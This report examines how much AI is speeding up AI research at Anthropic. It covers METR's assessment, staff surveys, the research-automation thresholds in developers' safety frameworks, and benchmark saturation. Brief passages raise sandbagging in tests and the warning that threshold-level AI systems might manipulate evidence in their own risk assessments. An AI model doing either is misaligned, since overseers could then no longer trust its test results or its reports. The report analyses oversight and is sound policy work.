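The new code may also be worth less than the old. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a project when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold, and the rise in research output to about twofold. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, since code per person went from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in the two quarters after AI was already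 writing most of the code.

Other code works but hardly helps the research. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, which they would never have written by hand. Some people may also write more code because it has become more fun. Taking all this into account, Kwa estimated about 2.5 times as much output per researcher. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. His calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with reading, planning or analysis, so the figure would be higher if it does.

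Company-wide progress speeds up less than researchers' output because research also depends on computing power. Kwa used a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, if researchers got 2.8 times as much done, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.8, and doubling it would take 3.5 times as much labour. Cotra's estimate of 4 to 9 times is higher mainly because she also allows for progress from larger training runs. An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace.

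### What staff believe and what trials find

A simpler approach is to ask the researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold productivity gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an even higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12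 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Cotra notes that this figure is close to her own very uncertain estimate of the labour speed-up needed to double progress.

The best-known reason to distrust such answers is an experiment from early 2025. METR had 16 open-source developers work on issues in their own projects and randomly chose which issues they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is out of date, because models were far weaker then and many participants had little experience with them. But the experiment is still relevant because it showed that skilled people could be wrong about whether AI was helping them, even after finishing the work.

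A randomised trial is the obvious way to correct for this, but it has become harder to run. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with these tasks. METR was probably also missing the most enthusiastic users, and concluded that its new estimate was likely a lower bound. The problem will grow as AI improves, because working without it will add more time to each task. An AI company would also have to take its best tools away from some researchers while its competitors kept theirs.

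METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. People usually think about AI's benefit in terms of speed, or how long a task would have taken without it. METR tried to get better answers by also asking about value, for instance how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. Speed and value can differ a lot. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a lot of time on something that may hardly matter to the project.

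The median answer for speed was 3 times, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Anthropic's polls asked about output and speed, so they probably overstate the gain in useful research even if people judged their own speed correctly.

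METR doubts the higher answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's main advice to AI companies is to ask about value, and to survey managers or people who study productivity rather than the researchers themselves. METR also wrote in May that problems such as the number of respondents and the wording made one of Anthropic's surveys nearly useless as evidence of risk.

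Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are more useful for detecting change than for measuring the size of the speed-up. If the same people answer the same question every quarter, a steep rise in their estimates probably reflects a real increase, though they could have become more overconfident. Using such a survey as a tripwire would also give employees a reason to answer low if they knew that a high average could lose them access to their best model.

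### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect on progress itself is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell its shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR had access from August 12 to October 29. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

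METR's staff investigated whether progress had sped up and, if so, how much of the speed-up was due to AI. They held about fifteen interviews and studied records of internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

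METR plotted each model's AECI score by release date or, for models that Anthropic never released, by the day most employees got access. In its main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, the newer trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

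The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include, or for the fact that the steps of a capability index need not be equal, which matters a great deal when comparing slopes. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well, and the benchmark scores can't show which is right.

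| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, earlier estimate without the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, with the redacted evidence | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

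METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, which would make 1.4 the misleading figure.

### A jump or a faster pace

Including the unreleased models raised the estimate slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.9, but it also changed how the scores could be interpreted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and then continued to rise at the old pace.

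Later models help to separate these cases. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. A single jump of 14 points followed by the old pace adds 29 points in the first year, the same as a steady pace of 29 points a year. In the second year, the company that jumped gains 15 points, while the faster company gains 29. The newest models therefore reveal the difference, and in this case Anthropic had not released them. Their scores continued to climb along the steeper line, so METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

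There could also have been both a one-time jump and a lasting increase in pace. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. The distinction matters a lot in practice because only a faster pace keeps shortening the time people have to respond. In dprkay's version, the lasting increase in pace is about two-thirds of what METR's main estimate implies (0.63 compared with 0.9).

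The chart has too few internal models to settle this conclusively. Two of them have the same dates as public models, which dprkay takes to mean that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent information than separate models would.

### What else could have caused it

Even if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, AI may not be the reason. METR confidently ruled out the possibility that the company had begun to increase its training compute faster. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

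The most detailed rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Each company appears to have doubled its pace once. If OpenAI's change of pace in 2024 had come from reasoning training and Anthropic's from AI help with research, one might expect OpenAI to have doubled its pace twice, to four times its starting pace. New training methods could produce an effect of this size, since reasoning models improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as other models on three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability.

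METR partly agrees with this account. It thought other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI's help people now try far more ideas.

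The two accounts imply different trends. OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after its change in 2024, as one would expect from a new method that raises the rate of improvement once. If AI help is the cause at Anthropic, the pace should rise further as the models get better, unless something else holds it back. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Another year of scores would therefore help show which account is right, but a company that waited for those scores would spend the year using increasingly strong models.

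For now, outsiders have to decide how much to trust people who saw more of the evidence than they did. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This counts in METR's favour, because people who change their minds against their own forecasts have usually seen persuasive evidence. But METR acknowledges that the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

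The 80% also affects what "twice as fast" means. If the old pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI. Its acceleration factor is 2 compared with the earlier period, but about 1.7 compared with the same period without AI. If the current pace is instead 1.3 or 3, which METR also considered possible, the second factor is about 1.2 or 2.1. Whether a company has reached a doubling caused by AI could therefore depend on which comparison a rule uses.

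### Measured speed-up as a trigger

These company figures describe research that has already taken place, whereas we can only guess from a benchmark score how much a model will accelerate research. The figures reflect bottlenecks, useless code, time spent on checking and the benefit of running thousands of agents at once, none of which any outside test includes. They are therefore better evidence of the danger that a tripwire on AI research is supposed to detect.

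They come late, however. The faster pace in METR's data began in October 2025, and METR published its assessment thirteen months later. Anthropic had its own estimates earlier. Mowshowitz mentions one of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Part of the delay would remain even if everyone published immediately. Staff have to use a new model for some time before their faster work leads to a better one, and no one can measure how good the better model is until the company already has it.

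An acceleration factor also describes a whole company over a period in which its staff used several models, but a restriction has to apply to particular models. If Anthropic's pace doubled over a year in which its researchers moved from one Claude model to the next, nobody could tell from the doubling which model to withdraw, or whether going back to the previous one would be enough.

An assessment like METR's is too slow to repeat for every model. It took about 27 working weeks of staff time and required the company's cooperation, whereas an outside tester can finish a set of automatically scored tasks within days or weeks. Easily collected figures, such as code per person and spending on agents, are available every day, but they are the least direct measures of research progress. A company could lower them without slowing its research, for example by having its models write more compact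 code.

Testers can run a benchmark before any employee uses the model, but they don't know which score is dangerous. Company records can help show this afterwards. If the pace of research doubled once staff had models that scored 60% on a certain benchmark, other companies would have a reason to set their limits below 60%. However, the first company would have had to take the risk to find this out, and the next model might be more or less capable of research at the same score.

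A company can shorten the wait by giving a new model to a few teams first and comparing their work with that of teams still using the old one. Even a few weeks of data on finished experiments, human interventions and defects found in review would show more about how the model changes research than a benchmark would. Every team would still have some AI, so this would avoid most of the trouble METR had with developers who refused to work without it. The comparison would measure only the gain over the previous model, so the company would have to add up the gains across generations to notice a gradual acceleration. The company would also have to let some teams use the model before deciding whether to allow internal use, which is acceptable only if it can contain and monitor the model during the trial.

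## How developers define the dangerous level, and how one threshold was judged

The leading developers define the dangerous level of AI research ability in safety policies that they write, interpret and revise themselves. They have described it in three main ways: a model can replace a junior researcher, AI progress speeds up by a set factor (two for Anthropic, five for OpenAI), or AI does all of the research. Anthropic has used all three. In 2026 it judged twice whether its models had reached the dangerous level, and METR checked its reasoning both times.

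### What the frameworks count as dangerous

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. Its threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it thinks models are probably strongest in this field and easier to assess. Faster AI research could also quickly bring on all the other dangers.

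Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI capabilities as a whole improve at double the normal rate. This counts only if automated research, rather than new staff or more computers, plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

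In Anthropic's example of the doubling, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, and effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

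The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. One way to test this would be to ask staff the question METR put to technical workers, which was how many copies of themselves their team would have to hire to replace the AI. But staff who joined after 2024 would have no earlier experience at the company to compare with.

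OpenAI defines its Critical level as fully automated AI R&D and gives two alternative signs of it. The early sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In OpenAI's example, each generation takes four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations, and made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could confirm that it had reached the Critical level. A company that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

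Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets separate levels for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. According to FutureSearch (2026), which makes forecasts about AI, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report a crossing by late 2027.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Evidence that could show this | What the company has planned or promised |
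|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Models complete whole research programmes without staff | Log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve security, publish risk reports |
| Anthropic, doubling | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research | Capability trends over several model generations, plus an estimate of AI's share in the change | The same |
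| OpenAI, High | The model is worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher | Researchers' output compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI R&D is fully automated | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

### What follows from a crossing

Under most of these responses, the company's staff can still use the model. OpenAI's table of safeguards lists only security controls for High self-improvement. For High ability in cybersecurity, it also lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, to be in place before large-scale internal use. The stricter rule for cybersecurity is odd, because research ability has most of its effect inside the company. OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly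 as a point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

Halting development at the Critical level would go further than banning internal use, but the halt would last only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines that standard. The post also says the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

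An OpenAI model has reached a Critical level once, in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet that threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the model did meet the threshold and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. So a developer can announce that a model has met a threshold even when doing so is against its commercial interest. However, OpenAI announced this alongside a plan for release, and it was still strengthening the necessary safeguards when it already had the model.

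In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic made a firmer promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer past the research threshold would have to argue convincingly that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not cause a catastrophe with the company's less restricted internal tools. Its security would also have to be roughly at the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

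Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is somewhat persuasive in a close race, but it gives every developer the same reason to keep going, and an if-then commitment is much weaker when it depends on what competitors do.

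Anthropic still promises to delay in one case. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Crossing the threshold can therefore lead to a delay, even though it doesn't automatically restrict internal use.

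### Two thresholds from outside the companies

In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. The proposal did not define meaningful approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question, following a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. It defines two thresholds, each with safeguards that companies should have ready before reaching it.

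AI agents cross the first threshold when they automate most internal research and engineering. They have done so if the company would lose more by no longer using them for its software research than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, this happens once AI more than doubles what each person gets done. Kwa's rough estimate of 2.5 times for Anthropic's researchers would put Anthropic past that point. Technical workers reported 1.4 to 2 times when METR asked about value, which would put a company at or below it.

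AI agents cross the second threshold if they can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for instance within a year, using less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold, since rapid improvement through software alone may not be possible. No company could safely test whether AI can cross it, because a successful test would produce the dangerous system.

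Clymer and colleagues say that before the first threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. Before the second, developers should be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from theft by people or by AI. The researchers do not ask companies to stop using models at either threshold, and call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They estimate that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began work only at the threshold would wait a long time before it could use the model safely.

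### A survey of sixteen people

In 2025 Anthropic's policy still had a lower and more concrete threshold. The company split its AI research threshold in two that March, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). A model crossed the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had identified and reduced the main risks from models pursuing harmful goals.

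On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated and could no longer provide reassurance, so its February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

METR obtained the questions and described them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important one asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it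 was 45%. A unanimous vote for that answer would therefore have been compatible with a high risk.

Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold as defined. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not say.

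METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, the procedure biased the result toward lower risk, because Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied high risk. If some of the other eleven respondents had also misread the question, or had underestimated the model, nobody would have found out.

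The wording may have influenced the answers too. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the next of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input to the decision on that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that the answers were coarse and that, in its experience, people judge AI's effect on their work badly. It especially doubted that staff could say what a model might do with better tools after using it only briefly.

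METR recommended offering an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage, and using neutral wording and a larger sample. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long the participants had used the model. It suggested tracking figures that might give earlier warning, including the efficiency of algorithms and spending on different inputs to AI research.

### Why METR still agreed

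Besides the survey, METR questioned Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR agreed with the premise and the conclusion but marked the step between them "uncertain". If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still become massively faster. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of how well models do in each field.

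METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, including capability index results and examples of the model's mistakes. This helped, but METR still needed outside evidence. METR's own tests had shown weaknesses in Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there was no credible report of the model substantially automating any risky field of science.

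A company can't rely on this second reason when deciding whether its staff may use a new model. Months of uneventful public use can show that a past decision was safe, but a new internal model has no such record. The review also took time. METR received the supplementary material on March 6 and delivered its two final versions on April 27. In March, Anthropic's research teams were already using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's conclusions did not cover.

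### From a junior researcher to a doubling

Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which described a dangerous level at which AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, on April 2, Anthropic specified the first meaning and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

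The two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress takes at least 4 to 9 times as much research labour. In Anthropic's March poll, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. The company had not passed the threshold on the reading it chose, overall progress, but it would already have passed it on the productivity reading if the poll was accurate. Anthropic probably meant overall progress from the start, since its 2025 policy also referred to the rate of effective scaling. But the wording allowed a much stricter rule at a time when the difference would have mattered.

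By July the definition had become more detailed. Version 3.4 measures the doubling against two rates, the one Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. Using the fastest rate instead of the average makes the threshold harder to reach and protects against a false alarm when progress is only recovering from a slow period. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the general change as one from simple statements to more specific ones.

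The definition no longer includes the ability to do a junior researcher's work. Only the replacement of Anthropic's entire research staff or a doubled pace now counts. A model that could do everything an entry-level researcher does might arrive well before either, so the policy lost its earliest warning at about the time Anthropic found it hard to rule out that a model had reached that level. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

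A measured doubling has an advantage over the survey question because the pace of progress leaves a record that outsiders can examine. Survey respondents can only imagine whether a model could replace junior researchers while the company still employs them. The record became more valuable as tests stopped producing clear results. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests before, and METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's ability. METR also noticed that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. Based on these observations, the general trend and a little information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't completely and reliably take over frontier research projects lasting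 several weeks.

### Slightly less than two

Anthropic applied the updated threshold in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. In the public version, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so it concluded that the threshold had not been met. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, noted that the company was less confident of this than before.

In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

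In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a factor of 2 turns a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute into an 81-fold gain, while a factor of 1.97 turns it into a 76-fold gain. Nobody could tell these apart in practice, and no safety argument depends on the difference. But the two factors fall on opposite sides of a sharp limit, so an honest report has to include how close the estimate is to the limit and how uncertain it is. The public statement was accurate as an estimate, but it left out that the company thought the opposite conclusion plausible.

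On November 5, METR published its judgment that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Agreement that the risk was low therefore doesn't settle whether the rule should have taken effect.

If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, two provisions of its policy would have applied. The first requires a full external review whenever Anthropic removes important information from the published report. This might have changed little, since Anthropic had invited METR to examine the company anyway. The second is a promise to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, and it doesn't have to decide if it finds that the threshold has not yet been crossed.

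### A doubling of what

Much of the uncertainty about the factor of two comes from what it is compared with. The rules and estimates use different baselines:

| Rule or estimate | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | The expected rate, and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without significant AI help |
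| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| OpenAI, High | The company's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The time that equal progress took in 2024 |

METR's later estimate of 1.9, from Anthropic's capability index, cannot be compared directly with the threshold in version 3.4. The estimate's baseline includes a period when Anthropic's progress was relatively slow, so the factor would be lower if measured against the company's fastest earlier period. The baseline also includes eight months in which staff already had Claude Code. If that tool sped up research, the factor would be higher if measured against a period without AI help. However, AI slowed developers down in METR's trial from early 2025, which suggests that the early tools contributed little. METR's overall judgement of "about twice as fast" also concerned well-specified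 tasks, whereas the policy refers to capabilities in aggregate, which would fall below two if progress on open-ended work were slower.

Anthropic's definition of the doubling is ambiguous. It compares the observed pace with the rate the company would expect and with its fastest rate "in the absence of significant AI contributions". That last phrase may apply to both rates or only to the second. If "the rate we'd expect" means the old trend, the company has reached a doubling by METR's central estimate. If it means the rate expected today without AI, the same estimate gives a factor of only about 1.7, which is some way below the threshold.

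Anthropic also puts no number on "substantially attributable", though METR's 80% would satisfy almost any reading. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic mainly benefited late from reinforcement learning, AI's share might be too small to count, but the policy requires only that a large share be plausible. This low standard makes the threshold more cautious, since a company can't avoid it by showing that another explanation is possible. Anthropic could fix the other ambiguities by specifying the index, the baseline years, the date of the data and the margin of error it allows.

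### Rules that change as models approach them

Some of the reasons developers have given for changing their rules are good. Anthropic calls its policy a living document and says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. Its early policy supports this. That policy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as one benchmark for autonomy. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and METR still judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. If Anthropic had treated that benchmark as a permanent limit, it would have withheld models unnecessarily.

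OpenAI gave different reasons for its 2025 revision. It was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also moved self-improvement out of a broader category called model autonomy, because a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is a separate risk that needs its own tests. OpenAI rewrote its rules in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and Astra's results, and amending rules after such events is better than learning nothing from them.

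But the people who revise the rules are also bound by them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside reviewers such as METR can criticise a company's decision but can't overrule it.

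The forum post on OpenAI's red line proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the post, the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), but none for self-improvement. Even well-informed criticism doesn't always change the verdict. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's August report concedes versions of his objections at several points, but that these concessions don't affect its conclusions.

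Models may soon take part in developers' self-assessments. In the August report, Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems at the level of its research threshold might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence, so it recommends very high standards of proof. But a company that needs to assess new models every few months will be tempted to let AI do more of the assessing.

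Revisions would raise less suspicion if a company applied both the old and the new wording to its models for a time. For its July 2026 models, Anthropic would have had to answer both whether any could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and whether progress had doubled. If the answers differed, readers would know that the new wording had changed the outcome. Anthropic publishes the earlier wording and a record of the changes, so outsiders can attempt the comparison, but only the company has the evidence to complete it.

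## Test error, safety margins and testing frequency

Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration was just below the threshold of two. A benchmark score can be just as close to a threshold. It can also be well below the threshold only because the test was too easy to measure a stronger model's ability or because the testers failed to get the model's best work. Even an accurate score goes out of date while the company trains its next model. A trigger therefore has to be set below the dangerous level, by a margin that depends on how large the errors are and how often the company tests.

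### Models at the ceiling of a test

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates saturation with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be due to chance. A tripwire set at 95% on MMLU would never trip, however capable models became.

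A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation shows up as a wider margin of error. To measure one, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its set had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four of them reliably, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's estimates for three Anthropic models show how little the headline figure can settle:

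| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of the interval divided by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 |

METR (2026) gave the interval for Opus 4.5 in a January note that warned against treating time horizons as precise. For Mythos Preview, it reported only a lower bound because the model had reached the ceiling of the test. Suppose a company had promised to restrict any model with a horizon of 40 hours or more. The 16-hour figure is below that threshold, but METR's data were compatible with a horizon above 40 hours or below 10, so the company could not have determined from the test whether the model had crossed the threshold.

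The main cause is the small number of long tasks. In March METR's set had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. When METR enlarged the set in January, some models' estimated horizons fell by as much as 57% and others rose by as much as 55%.

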